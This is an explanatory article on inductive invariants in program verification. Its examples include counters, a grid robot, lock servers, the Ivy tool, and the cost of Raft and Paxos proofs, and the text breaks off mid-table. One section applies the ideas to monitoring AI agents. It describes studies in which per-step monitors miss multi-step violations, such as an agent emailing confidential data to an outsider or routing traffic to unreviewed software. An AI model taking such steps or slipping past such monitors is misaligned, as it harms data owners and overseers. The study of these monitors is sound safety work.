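# Inductive invariants: when checking each step is enough, and why the right invariant is hard to find

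## States, steps and proof by induction

An inductive invariant is a condition on the state of a system that is true when the system starts and that no step can make false. Computer scientists use such conditions to prove that a program, a network protocol or a circuit never does some particular bad thing, no matter how long it runs or in what order events arrive. They are useful mainly because they save labour. Even a small system can have more possible runs than anyone could inspect, but it usually has only a few kinds of step, and someone with the right condition needs to check each kind only once. Finding that condition is the hard part, because the obvious candidate usually fails. The same method and the same difficulty apply to plans, including those that AI systems now write and people have to approve.

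### States and steps

A *state* is a complete description of the system at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, takes the idea from physics. Six numbers, three for position and three for momentum, describe a planet orbiting a star. They are enough to compute the planet's orbit but not to forecast its weather, because they leave out its mountains and oceans. A program's state is the value of every variable.

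A *step* is one change from a state to a next state, and the *step relation* is the set of all steps the system may take. It can allow several steps from the same state, because a user may type anything, a disk may fail, and two processes that share a computer may run in either order. The initial states and the step relation make up the *model*. In a model of a plan, the step relation has to include the world's responses as well as the planner's actions.

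The method assumes that what the system can do next depends only on its current state. Lamport calls this assumption history independence. If past events affect what the system can do next, the state must include some record of them.

A state is *reachable* if some sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state. Initial states are also reachable, by a sequence of zero steps.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the term "safety" for statements that something will not happen, and paired it with "liveness", for statements that something must happen. "The program never prints a wrong answer" is a *safety property*, while "the program eventually prints an answer" is a liveness property. The 2025 book gives an exact test, which is that a run satisfies a safety property if and only if every finite beginning of the run satisfies it. So if a run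 violates a safety property, some finite beginning of it already does, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Lamport points out that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, so a proof of safety is not evidence that the system is useful.

A safety property is usually a condition that every reachable state must satisfy (rules about the order of past events need an extra variable to record them). A condition that is true in every reachable state is an *invariant*. An *inductive invariant* is a stricter kind. It must be true in every initial state, and every step from a state that satisfies it, reachable or not, must lead to a state that also satisfies it.

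### The three conditions

Write *Init* for the condition that describes the initial states, *Next* for the step relation, *Safe* for the safety property and *I* for the candidate invariant. The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". A prime refers to the state after a step, so I′ means that I is true afterwards. Three things then need proof:

1. Init ⇒ I. Every initial state satisfies I.
2. I ∧ Next ⇒ I′. If I is true and the system takes any step it is allowed to take, I is true afterwards.
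3. I ⇒ Safe. Every state that satisfies I is safe.

These conditions are enough to show that every reachable state is safe. Any reachable state sₖ is the end of some sequence of allowed steps s₀ → s₁ → … → sₖ, where s₀ is an initial state. I is true in s₀ because every initial state satisfies it. If I is true in a state sⱼ before sₖ, it is also true in sⱼ₊₁, because allowed steps preserve I. By induction on the number of steps, I is true in sₖ, and since I implies Safe, sₖ is safe.

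The argument doesn't depend on the size of k, so the same proof covers a run of three steps and a run of a billion. It also doesn't depend on the order in which different kinds of step occur, so the method suits systems whose events can interleave in many ways.

A system usually has several kinds of step, such as "send a message" and "receive a message", so in practice people split the middle condition into a *step check* for each kind. They check each kind separately, assuming only that I is true beforehand. According to Løvengreen's *Invariants*, a set of university course slides, a kind of step passes if, from any state that satisfies I, either the system cannot take the step or taking it leads to a state that also satisfies I.

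A proof of an invariant applies only to the states and steps in the model. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is correct, but Lamport notes that a program for it will give wrong answers if the operating system can change the program's variables while it runs. A proof that leaves the operating system out of the step relation is still valid, but it doesn't apply to a computer where such changes can happen.

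### A counter that adds two

A counter c starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step. Init is c = 0, and Next is c′ = c + 2. The safety property is that c is never 7.

The property is true, since the counter runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. If we use it as its own invariant, with I as "c ≠ 7", it holds at the start but fails the step check. When c is 5, I is true, but the next step makes c equal to 7.

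The counter never reaches 5, but the step check can't use that fact, because it may assume only "c ≠ 7", which is true of 5. The step from 5 to 7 is a *counterexample to induction*, meaning a step from a state that satisfies the condition to one that does not, even if the first state never occurs. The idea is as old as the method. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, defined a counterexample for a single command as a choice of values that makes the condition true on entry and false on exit.

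Now let I be "c is even". Zero is even, and if c is even then so is c + 2, so I holds throughout a run of any length. Since 7 is not even, c is never 7.

An inductive invariant must include every reachable state and exclude every unsafe one, and no step may lead out of it. It may also include safe states that are never reached. "Even", for example, is true of −4 and many other values that the counter never takes. Although "even" is a stronger statement than "not 7", only "even" passes the step check.

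Saying that c is even also implies that c is a whole number. Lamport insists on writing such facts out, as type invariants, because without them nothing can be deduced about the next state. Most mathematicians would leave them out as obvious, but he thinks neglecting such details causes many program errors.

### Replaying a run is a different job

People use the phrase "checking each step" for two activities that have little in common.

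One is replay, which means checking every state in a complete record of a run. The result covers only that run. Euclid's method, for example, starts with two numbers and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. From 12 and 16 the states are (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4) and (4, 4), and anyone can confirm that the greatest common divisor is 4 in each. Replay needs neither induction nor a cleverly chosen condition, because the inspector can test the property itself on each state and doesn't have to consider states that did not occur. For the counter, replay means reading 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and seeing no 7.

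The other activity is to check one kind of step by itself, for every state it might start from. Suppose x and y are positive and x is larger. Any number that divides both x and y also divides x − y, and any number that divides both x − y and y also divides x. Replacing x with x − y therefore leaves the pair's common divisors unchanged, including the greatest one. This holds for 12 and 16 and for every other pair. When the two numbers become equal, each is the greatest common divisor of the original pair.

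Replay works very well when the run is over or when only one run is possible, but it predicts future runs poorly. Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, described how programmers at the time tried a program on particular cases and, after a reasonable variety had worked, believed that it always would. This belief is especially shaky when several processes run at once. Lamport warns that such a program can run correctly for years and then start to fail often, because a small change in the hardware or the operating system has produced a new order of events.

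A *model checker* is a tool that works through all the possible runs of a system. It usually has to do this on a small instance, with a few processes or a few messages in transit. Lamport considers this very effective at finding errors, but someone still has to judge whether the small instance is a good guide to the large one.

The distinction matters when someone reads through a plan that nobody has carried out yet. The reader pictures the situation after each step, finds it acceptable, and moves on. This checks one imagined run, which is enough if each step can have only one outcome. Otherwise, a later step may start from a situation the reader never pictured.

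### Conditions between the steps of a plan

A plan with a fixed list of steps does not need one condition that holds throughout. It can have a different condition at each point. Number the steps of an n-step plan from 0 to n − 1, and place conditions A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ before, between and after them. The initial states must satisfy A₀, and each step must turn its own condition into the next one:

Aᵢ ∧ Stepᵢ ⇒ Aᵢ₊₁′

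If the bad thing must never happen, every condition has to imply Safe. If only the outcome matters, only Aₙ has to imply the desired result. The induction is the same as before. Checking step 40 requires reading only A₄₀, the step and A₄₁. Step 17 can be replaced with a different action without rechecking the other steps, as long as the new action still takes any state satisfying A₁₇ to one satisfying A₁₈.

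Hoare gave this arrangement its standard notation. P{Q}R means that if P is true before the program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. His rule of composition joins two programs whenever the condition that the first one guarantees is the condition that the second one requires. His worked example divides x by y using only subtraction, with r for the remainder and q for the quotient:

- Set r to x. Now x = r + y × 0.
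- Set q to 0. Now x = r + y × q.
- As long as y ≤ r, subtract y from r and then add 1 to q.

For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) to (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), where it stops. The number of repetitions depends on the input, so nobody can write a separate condition for each one in advance. Hoare's rule of iteration therefore uses the same condition for every repetition. If one pass through the loop preserves x = r + y × q, then any number of passes preserves it. When the loop ends, r is also smaller than y, so q is the correct quotient and r is the correct remainder.

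When the conditions A₀ to Aₙ are all the same, that single condition is called an inductive invariant. The proof then doesn't depend on the length of the run or the order of its steps. A chain of differing conditions holds only for the sequence of steps it was written for.

In Hoare's notation, a statement about a program's result applies only if the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes, so the statement is still true because there is no result that could make it false.

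The loop also shows that we have to choose what counts as one step. Between the subtraction and the addition in each pass, x = r + y × q is false, but x = r + y × (1 + q) is true. If the whole pass is one step, the model doesn't include this intermediate state. If each assignment is a step, the invariant has to cover it as well. We can do that by making the current position in the program part of the state and writing an invariant that specifies what is true at each position. The same method combines any chain A₀ to Aₙ into one invariant. Lamport observes that finer steps make the invariant more complicated.

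### Where the method comes from

Floyd attached a proposition to each connection between commands in a flowchart. For each command, he required a proof that if the proposition on entry is true, the proposition on exit will be true too. It follows by induction on the number of commands executed that if the program starts with a true proposition, each later proposition is true when the program reaches it. Floyd said the method was not original and traced its ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. He also proved that programs stop by finding a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease for ever. Hoare described his own treatment as essentially Floyd's, applied to program texts instead of flowcharts.

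Neither scheme was built for several processes running at once. In Lamport's 1977 example, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out, and the property to prove is that the number of messages stays between 0 and the buffer's capacity. Floyd's checks work for each process on its own, but a condition that was true when the consumer reached some point can be made false by the producer before the consumer takes its next step. So the proof needs a second round of checks to show that no step of either process can falsify a condition attached to the other. Any plan that several parties carry out together needs the same kind of check.

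In 1975, Edward Ashcroft had instead used a single assertion about the state of the whole program. At first Lamport and most of his colleagues thought that attaching separate conditions to the program text was a great improvement on this. But in a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport wrote that "Ashcroft got it right", because separate annotations usually make things more complicated and, worse, draw attention away from the one global invariant that matters.

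## Why a true property can fail the step check

The counter that adds two never reaches 7, but "c is never 7" fails the step check because a step from 5 leads to 7, even though the counter never reaches 5. Most true safety properties fail in the same way. A robot on a grid shows why more clearly, because its states fit on a sheet of paper and several different invariants prove it safe.

### A robot near a danger zone

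*Lecture 4 and 7*, notes for a University of Washington course on distributed systems, describes a robot that starts at the point (0, 5) on a grid of whole numbers. At each step it can move either north, from (x, y) to (x, y+1), or south-east, from (x, y) to (x+1, y−1). Every point within distance 3 of the origin is dangerous, so the safety property is x² + y² > 9.

The robot never enters the danger zone. Its coordinates add up to 5 at the start, a move north raises the sum by 1, and a move south-east leaves it the same. The sum therefore never falls below 5. The largest sum in the danger zone is 4, at (2, 2).

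The property still fails the step check. The point (1, 3) is safe, since 1 + 9 = 10, but one move south-east leads to (2, 2), which is unsafe, since 4 + 4 = 8. This step is a counterexample to induction. The robot can never take it, because it can never reach (1, 3), where the coordinates add up to only 4.

There are sixteen such steps, seven north and nine south-east. For example, the step from (0, −4) to (0, −3) enters the zone from below, and the step from (−3, 3) to (−2, 2) enters it from the north-west. Excluding their starting points one at a time doesn't work. If we add "and the robot is not at (1, 3)" to the property, the step from (0, 4) to (1, 3) becomes a new counterexample. If we also exclude (0, 4), the step from (−1, 5) to (0, 4) replaces it, and so on forever up the diagonal.

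A single condition excludes all of these points at once. Let I be x + y ≥ 5. The three conditions from the induction rule are then easy to prove:

- **The start satisfies I.** 0 + 5 = 5.
- **Both kinds of step preserve I.** After a move north the sum is x + y + 1, which is at least 6. After a move south-east it is (x + 1) + (y − 1) = x + y, which is still at least 5.
- **I implies safety.** For any two numbers, 2(x² + y²) = (x + y)² + (x − y)². If x + y ≥ 5, the first square on the right is at least 25, and the second is never negative. So x² + y² is at least 12.5, which is more than 9.

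The closest the robot can actually get is (2, 3) or (3, 2), where x² + y² is 13.

### What a counterexample to induction shows

A counterexample to induction proves that a property is not inductive, but the property may still hold in every real run. If the system can reach the state where the counterexample's step begins, it can also take the step, so the property is false. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *CIll* that if a property is an invariant, all its counterexamples to induction start from unreachable states. But finding one unreachable starting state doesn't prove that the property is an invariant, because another counterexample may start from a reachable state.

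The step check uses only the condition and the step relation, not the initial states, so it cannot distinguish a real danger from an unreachable state. An exercise in University of Washington's *Section 2 worksheet* changes only the robot's start, moving it to (0, −5). The step check on x² + y² > 9 still fails on the same sixteen steps. But two moves north now take the robot through (0, −4) and into the danger zone, so a counterexample that was harmless from the original start is now a path the robot can take.

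Both kinds can occur in one model. *Counterexamples To Induction*, a lesson for users of the Forge modelling tool, examines binary search, which looks for an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The candidate invariant is that the item, if it is in the list, lies between the positions *low* and *high*. The step check fails partly because of a real bug. Programs usually compute the midpoint as (low + high) / 2, and on a 32-bit machine the sum can be too large to store. If low is 2.5 billion and high is 3 billion, the sum wraps round to about 1.2 billion, which puts the "midpoint" far outside the range. The lesson avoids this by assuming that the list is short enough for the sum to fit. Other counterexamples begin in states that the search never reaches, and a stronger invariant is needed to rule those out.

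Testing whether a counterexample's starting state is reachable means exploring whole runs, which the step check was meant to avoid. Practical Alloy's *Inductive invariants* shows the difference in time with a model of a file-sharing service. Checking that every shared file is uploaded and not in the trash took a couple of minutes over runs of any length, but less than a second by induction. A weaker property, that every shared file is uploaded, is also true but fails the step check. In the counterexample, a file is both shared and in the trash, and emptying the trash removes it. This can't happen in a real run, because users can't share a file once they have deleted it. Searching every run to confirm this would use up the time saved by the step check.

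Practitioners sometimes wonder whether a counterexample to induction is a false alarm when it starts from an unreachable state. Cao (2025), in *Discussion*, a thread on a forum for users of Lamport's specification language TLA+, described an invariant that earlier work claimed to have proved inductive, but for which a second tool had found such a counterexample. Stephan Merz replied that an unreachable starting state indicates that the invariant is too weak, and asked whether the old proof still passed. His question mattered because, if both tools were checking the same model, the proof and the counterexample could not both be correct. A correct counterexample from an unreachable state shows that the invariant isn't inductive, even though it doesn't show that the system can violate it.

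### The strongest and the weakest invariant

Every safe system has an inductive invariant, at least in principle. Howell and Kapritsos (2024) point out in *Inductive Invariants*, their course slides about the same robot, that the set of all reachable states is one. This set includes the initial states, any step from a reachable state leads to a reachable state, and if the system is safe, every state in the set is safe. It is also the strongest inductive invariant, because every other one must include all the reachable states.

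The robot's reachable states are the points with x ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ 5. The robot can get to any such point by making x moves south-east and then going north until it arrives.

The weakest inductive invariant that proves safety is the set of states from which no sequence of steps leads to a bad state. No step leaves this set, because if a step led from s to a state outside it, a bad state would be reachable from there, and so from s, which means s was not in the set either. The set contains no bad states, since a bad state leads to itself in zero steps, and it contains the initial states if the system is safe. No weaker invariant would work, because every state reachable from a state that satisfies an inductive invariant also satisfies it, and if the invariant implies safety, none of those states is bad.

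In the University of Washington worksheet, this set for the robot consists of the points where x + y ≥ 5, the points where x ≥ 4, and the single point (3, 1). Once x is 4, the robot has passed the danger zone and can't go back west. From (3, 1) it can move only to (3, 2) or (4, 0), which are both in the set.

Every inductive invariant that proves safety lies between the strongest and the weakest, and the useful ones are often somewhere in the middle. *IC3* (Somenzi and Bradley, 2011), a tutorial on an algorithm that searches for invariants, gives a system with three on-off variables. "The first variable is off" is enough to prove it safe, and is simpler than both the strongest and the weakest invariant. For the robot, x + y ≥ 5 is also simpler than both. It drops the constraint x ≥ 0, which reflects where the robot started, and excludes the point (3, 1), whose inclusion would reflect the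 exact shape of the danger zone, because the proof needs neither.

The difficulty is finding an invariant that someone can write down and check one step at a time. The set of all reachable states is a correct answer, but to confirm that they are all safe we would have to explore them, which is the original problem. For some systems, a given formal language can't express any suitable invariant. Traditional model checkers compute the smallest suitable invariant by working forward from the initial states, or the largest by working backward from the bad ones, but the description they have to store is often too large. Somenzi and Bradley write that outside a classroom, applying induction directly to the property "is bound to fail", and that research on checking safety has mostly been about what to do when it fails.

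### "Every step was approved, so the whole is safe"

People reason this way about plans, budgets and building works as well as programs. The inference is not valid on its own, but it becomes valid if two conditions hold. First, the reviewer approved each kind of step because, whatever its outcome, it preserves an inductive invariant that implies safety. Second, no other kind of step can happen, including changes in the outside world.

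The missing premise is usually that approval of one step guarantees what the reviewer assumed when approving the next. This premise is needed even in a plan with a fixed order, where the assumptions can differ from step to step. The blog Surfing Complexity illustrates the problem with a small program. A counter i starts at 1 or 2, and the program repeatedly tests whether i is greater than 0 and, if so, subtracts 1. The property i ≥ 0 is always true, but a reviewer who knows only this can't approve the subtraction, since i might be 0 and would become −1. The test just before the subtraction makes it safe, so the invariant has to include the fact that i is greater than 0 whenever the program is about to subtract.

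A step check is weakest when it approves actions by type alone. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an AI agent diagnosing a failed software deployment. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and send production traffic to the selected version, but the task forbids sending production traffic to an unreviewed version. Sending the traffic is therefore acceptable if the agent recorded a review after selecting the version, and forbidden if it skipped the review. The final action is the same in both cases, so a checker that sees only that action must give the same answer in both, and will be wrong in one.

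Suppose we add the review to the state and check the condition "if production traffic goes to a version, someone has reviewed it". The step check then fails when the agent sends traffic to an unreviewed version. This time the counterexample is a real danger, since the agent can reach the state where it starts in one permitted action. A stronger invariant can't help, so someone has to change the rules to stop the agent from sending the traffic until the review is done. The step check also fails when traffic is already flowing and the agent then selects an unreviewed version, which someone who considers only the first case could easily miss.

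Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, measured how well a judge without memory detects violations by an AI agent. In their standard example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. Each action looks harmless by itself. They recorded 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and compared several monitors on 72 of the runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. A language model that judged each step without seeing earlier ones caught 20 of the 38 violations and wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 safe runs. When it could see the three most recent actions, it caught 22 but wrongly flagged 16. Another monitor tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. It caught 36 and wrongly flagged 4.

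The comparison favours that last monitor, because the researchers used the same three categories to define a violation. The judge was also a small model, Claude Haiku. Still, the result fits the logic of the step check, which can't determine whether "the agent sends an email" is safe unless the state includes what the agent has read.

A reviewer can also wrongly approve a system when every step preserves the condition. The worksheet adds another bad point, (8, 8), to the robot's grid. Both moves still preserve x + y ≥ 5, so the step checks pass. But (8, 8) satisfies that condition, so the condition no longer implies safety, and the robot can reach (8, 8) in 19 moves.

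A reviewer who watches a live run and can veto each move needs less than an inductive invariant. With the robot at (1, 3), she can forbid the move south-east and allow the move north. This works as long as she knows the current state, can predict where each move leads, can stop any move, and always has a safe option left, even if that is only staying put. If the wind chooses the direction, she can't stop the robot from moving south-east once it is at (1, 3), so she would have had to keep the robot inside the weakest invariant from the start.

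*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the valid form of the inference to AI agents that call software tools. Each tool has a condition that must be true before the agent may call it and another that its result must satisfy. The system keeps a record of trusted facts and adds a result only after it passes the check. The usual induction then applies to an invariant of the record, with each accepted update as a step. But the proof covers only the record, not the tool's effects on the world. The system runs a tool before checking its result, so the tool may already have sent an email when the result fails. The invariant still holds in that case because the system leaves the record unchanged.

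## Strengthening a property by hand, and what it has cost

When a true property fails the step check, someone has to strengthen it by adding *clauses*, which are further conditions joined to the property by "and", until the whole passes. People usually run the check, work out why the system can never be in the first state of the counterexample, add that reason as a clause, and repeat. This takes minutes for a toy program, but it has taken months for the protocols that keep groups of servers consistent.

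### The loop and its two failures

The crudest version of the loop needs no insight at all. *Incremental Inductive Verification*, a set of course slides adapted from Luca Geatti's, sets it out as a procedure:

1. Take the property as the first candidate.
2. Run the step check, and stop if the candidate passes.
3. Otherwise, look at the state where the counterexample begins. If it is an initial state, the property is false.
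4. If it is not, add a clause that excludes this one state, and run the check again.

If the system has finitely many states, the procedure always finishes. Every state it excludes can reach an unsafe one, because each one leads in one step to an unsafe state or to a state already excluded. So if the property is true, the result is the weakest inductive invariant, written as a list of exceptions. The list may be far too long to read, and for the robot on its infinite grid it never ends.

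A person can do better by excluding the reason for the counterexample instead of only its state, as x + y ≥ 5 did for the robot. But first she has to decide whether the counterexample's first state is reachable. If it isn't, the candidate is too weak and needs another clause. If it is, the second state is reachable too. If the step made the original property false, the system can violate that property, and someone has to change the system. If the step made false a clause she added earlier, that clause is too strong, because it fails in a real run, and she has to relax or delete it.

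Zhang, Hance and colleagues, in *Inductive Invariants That Spark Joy*, describe the target as an invariant strong enough to be inductive, yet weak enough to include every reachable state. If a clause is too weak, the next check produces another counterexample, and another clause can be added. But a clause that is too strong excludes a reachable state, and adding more clauses never brings it back. Someone who doesn't notice this mistake can lose a lot of time. She excludes the reachable state where the next counterexample begins, then the state before it, working backwards along a valid run. She may find out only when a clause excludes an initial state.

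### One clause at a time, or all together

In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley uses two one-line programs to show that some clauses can be proved separately and others can't. Both programs start with x = 1 and y = 1 and repeat their line any number of times. The property to prove is y ≥ 1.

The first program replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x, using the old values of both. The pair (x, y) starts at (1, 1) and goes to (2, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 7). The property y ≥ 1 is true but fails the step check, because a step from (−1, 1) leads to (0, 0). In a real run x is never negative, so the natural clause to add is x ≥ 0. This clause passes the step check by itself, because if x is at least 0 then so is x + 1. Once it is established, the property also passes, because if y ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0, then y + x ≥ 1.

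The second program replaces both x and y with x + y, so the pair goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2), (4, 4) and (8, 8). The property y ≥ 1 fails on the same state as before, since (−1, 1) again leads to (0, 0). But x ≥ 0 no longer passes by itself, because (0, −1) leads to (−1, −1). The two conditions pass together, because if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, then x + y ≥ 1, so both conditions hold for the new values.

The proof can use y ≥ 1 to establish x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0 to establish y ≥ 1 without being circular, because it assumes both conditions about the state before a step and proves both about the state after it. The initial state satisfies both without any assumption.

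Bradley draws a practical rule from this. Someone testing a new clause may assume the property that she is still trying to prove, as long as the property passes in the end. With that help, x ≥ 0 passes in the second program too, and she can find the clauses one by one after all. The rule doesn't rescue every case. Suppose a program has a third variable z, also starting at 1, and replaces x, y and z with x + z, y + z and z + x. Then y ≥ 1 needs z ≥ 0, z ≥ 0 needs x ≥ 0, and x ≥ 0 needs z ≥ 0. Assuming y ≥ 1 helps with neither of the last two, so they have to go in as a pair. (Bradley's own three-variable example, with x + y, y + z and z + x, doesn't quite make his point. Given y ≥ 1, x ≥ 0 passes first, and then z ≥ 0 does.)

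Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, whose textbook Bradley starts from, strongly recommended proving clauses one at a time wherever possible, because this keeps the proof modular. It also protects against clauses that are too strong. A clause that passes by itself is true in every reachable state, whatever is added later. When clauses pass only as a group, none is proved until the last is in place, and a single clause that is too strong makes the whole group fail.

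### A lock server

Locks make a good exercise because the property is obvious and the invariant is not much harder to find. Howell and Kapritsos (2022), in *Formal Verification of Systems Software*, use a server that lends one lock to two clients. The property is that the two clients never hold the lock at the same time. A state records whether the server, client 1 and client 2 each have the lock, so there are eight states, six of them safe.

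Suppose the server can lend the lock when it has it, and a client can return it. Only three of the eight states are reachable, those where exactly one party has the lock. The property fails the step check because it allows an unreachable state where the server and client 1 both have the lock. From that state the server can lend the lock to client 2, and then both clients have it. The strongest invariant is "exactly one party has the lock", which is inductive. The weakest inductive invariant that proves the property is "at most one party has the lock". It adds only the state where nobody has the lock, from which no step is possible.

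In that model the lock changes hands instantly. Over a network it travels in messages. The server sends a grant, and the client that receives it holds the lock until it sends a release back to the server. The loop now takes longer. In the first counterexample, client A holds the lock while a grant for client B is in transit, and B receives it. We can add the clause that no grant is in transit while a client holds the lock. In the second, A holds the lock while the server also has it, and the server sends a grant, which makes the new clause false. So we add that the server doesn't have the lock while a client holds it. In the third, A holds the lock while a release is in transit, and the server receives the release.

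Followed to the end, this produces eight clauses besides the property. Six of them each forbid the lock from being in two different kinds of place at once, and the other two forbid two grants or two releases in transit. Anyone who sees the pattern can replace them with one sentence. Treat the lock as a token, and say that exactly one token exists, counting the server, the grant messages in transit, the clients that hold the lock, and the release messages in transit. Each of the four kinds of step then takes one token from one place and puts one in another:

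| Step | Token leaves | Token arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Server sends a grant | Server | Grant message |
| Client receives the grant | Grant message | Client |
| Client sends a release | Client | Release message |
| Server receives the release | Release message | Server |

The total starts at one and never changes, and with only one token there can't be two holders. *IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, uses an invariant of the same form for a lock that computers pass directly among themselves. The invariant is that either exactly one computer holds the lock or one transfer message is in flight.

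The loop's other outcomes appear when the network can lose messages. Losing a grant then takes the total from one to zero. This counterexample starts in a reachable state and makes the added clause false, so "exactly one token" is now too strong. "At most one token" still passes, since losing a message cannot raise the total. The property remains true, although the lock may never be granted again after a loss.

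If the network can copy messages, the property itself is false. Client A can receive a grant, use the lock and release it, and the server can then grant the lock to B. If a leftover copy of A's grant then arrives, both clients hold the lock. Adding clauses to the invariant cannot fix this, so the protocol has to change. Zhang and colleagues verify a version of a lock protocol in which every handover has a number, and a computer accepts the lock only from a message whose number is higher than the computer's own. An old copy therefore has no effect, and the invariant counts a message as a token only while its recipient could still accept it.

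### Ivy: the computer finds the counterexample, a person writes the clause

In 2016 Oded Padon, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues published Ivy, a tool built around this loop. It runs the step check on the user's candidate and, if the check fails, draws the smallest possible counterexample. The user decides what is wrong in the drawing and writes a clause that rules it out.

Shoham, in *Verification of Infinite-State Systems Using Decidable Logic*, a talk about the tool she helped to build, demonstrates it on computers arranged in a ring. Each computer has a unique number and sends it to the next computer. A computer that receives a higher number than its own passes it on, and one that receives its own number becomes the leader. The property is that there are never two leaders. It fails the step check, and the loop might then run as follows:

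- A is already the leader, and B is about to receive its own number. Add the clause that a leader has the highest number in the ring.
- B is about to receive its own number although C's is higher, so B will become a leader without having the highest number. Add the clause that only the highest number can be waiting at its own computer.
- B's number is waiting at the last computer before B, although it has already passed C, whose number is higher. Add the clause that a number cannot have passed a computer with a higher one.

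With these three clauses, the full invariant passes the check for rings of any size, because each clause forbids a pattern rather than a complete state. The picture of the third counterexample may also show other leaders and other waiting messages. The user deletes whatever doesn't contribute to the failure, and the new clause excludes every state that contains the remaining pattern, including states of much larger rings.

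The user has to judge which details to delete. If she keeps too many, the clause excludes only a few states and she gets nearly the same picture again. If she deletes too many, the clause becomes too strong. For example, without the detail that C's number is higher, the third clause would rule out any number passing any computer, and therefore any finished election in a ring of three or more.

Ivy limits what users can write so that the step check always ends in either a proof or a finite counterexample. In richer languages, the checker may run forever or give up, and then the user can't tell whether the clause is wrong or just hard to prove. But Ivy's restricted logic has no arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues point out that developers need creative workarounds to express something as ordinary as counting votes.

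### What large proofs have cost

The best-documented efforts are proofs about *consensus protocols*, which make a group of computers carry out the same commands in the same order even if some crash and the network loses messages. Paxos and Raft are the best known. People wrote these proofs before language models could, so the reported effort is human work.

In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, Woos, Wilcox and colleagues proved an implementation of Raft correct using Verdi, their framework for verifying distributed systems. The implementation has 530 lines of code, while the proof has about 50,000 lines and contains 90 invariants. About 85 of the invariants concern the system's internal state, and the rest connect that state to the requests and answers that clients see.

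One reason for the size is that the invariants depend on each other, as in Bradley's second program. Carrying out commands correctly depends on how the leader is chosen, because if a new leader lacked a command that the group had already committed to, the computers could end up disagreeing. So a proof about commands also has to show that elections preserve the condition it relies on.

Woos and colleagues began with a proof on paper, translated it for the proof checker, and then got stuck on a detail the paper version had missed. They revised the plan and redid every proof that the revision had broken. They report that getting stuck, revising and redoing proofs took most of the effort. Early on, one change of plan forced them to rewrite nearly every line of their first invariant's proof. Over about 18 months they developed ways to limit this rework, such as hiding the details of each part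 of the program behind a few proved facts, so that changing those details need not break other proofs.

They tested this when they swapped two operations in the program so that clients would get their answers sooner. Repairing the 85 internal invariants took about three hours because one shared argument covered them all, and the other five took about as long because each needed its own correction. They admit this change was close to a best case for their method.

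Woos and colleagues report that most of the effort in Gerwin Klein and colleagues' proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, also went into invariants about internal state. Among later changes to the kernel, Klein's team report that small local edits and new, independent features required less proof work, while large features that affected many parts of the kernel and fundamental changes to existing features required a disproportionate amount. The work of finding an invariant therefore continues after the first proof, because a new kind of step has to preserve every clause, including clauses written years earlier for other reasons.

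Hawblitzel and colleagues verified two complete systems, one of them a Paxos library, down to the bytes of the network packets. The project took about 3.7 person-years. According to Zhang and colleagues, who cite this work, finding and proving an inductive invariant for Paxos took months. Hawblitzel and colleagues write that choosing the right invariants requires a deep understanding of the protocol, and that people get better at it with experience. To make the job easier, they first proved the global invariants on an abstract protocol in which each step happens all at once and numbers can grow without limit. They then proved that the real code, with its packets and fixed-size numbers, follows that protocol.

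The length of a proof is a poor measure of how hard its invariant was to find. Zhang and colleagues count 4,581 lines for IronFleet's Paxos proof, less than a tenth of the Raft proof, although the two protocols do much the same job. Part of the difference is that the Raft team used Coq, where people write out most of the reasoning, while IronFleet used Dafny, which fills in many small steps automatically. Both totals also include work on running code. When Zhang's team proved only the Paxos protocol by hand in Dafny, they needed 856 lines and an invariant of 27 clauses. Those 27 clauses are probably closer to what someone had to discover.

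### Clauses that follow from single steps

Many of those clauses are routine. Zhang and colleagues show this with *two-phase commit*, a protocol for making a change on every computer in a group or on none of them. A coordinator asks the participants to vote, and commits only if all of them vote yes. The property is that if any participant has decided to commit, every participant wanted to commit.

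Their invariant links the two ends of that statement in stages. If a participant has decided to commit, a commit message exists. Every decision message matches the coordinator's own decision. If the coordinator has decided to commit, every participant wanted to. Proving that last link requires another condition in the invariant, that the coordinator's list of yes votes matches what the participants wanted. This in turn requires each vote message to report its sender's preference correctly.

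The clauses about messages need no insight into why the protocol works, since you can derive each one from the single step that sends or receives the message. Zhang and colleagues call such clauses *regular invariants* and recognise three types: those that relate a message to its sender or receiver, those that require a value such as a counter only ever to grow, and those that require a resource to have at most one owner, or to be in transit with no owner, like the token in the lock server. The clauses that take thought are the *protocol invariants*, which relate one computer's state to another's. An example is the clause linking the coordinator's decision to everyone's preferences.

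Their tool, Kondo, automates most of the rest. The developer first describes a simpler protocol in which every message arrives as soon as it is sent, and finds an inductive invariant for that. This removes many of the awkward states, just as the lock server was simpler when the lock changed hands instantly. Kondo then produces the version with a real network, generates the regular invariants from a few hints, proves them, and drafts the complete proof, leaving the developer to fill any gaps.

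The researchers compared this with fully manual proofs of ten protocols. The table below shows half of the results, and its last column counts only the generated clauses that the finished proof needed.

| Protocol | Clauses written without Kondo | Clauses written with Kondo | Clauses generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo server | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ring leader election | 6 | 1 | 2 |
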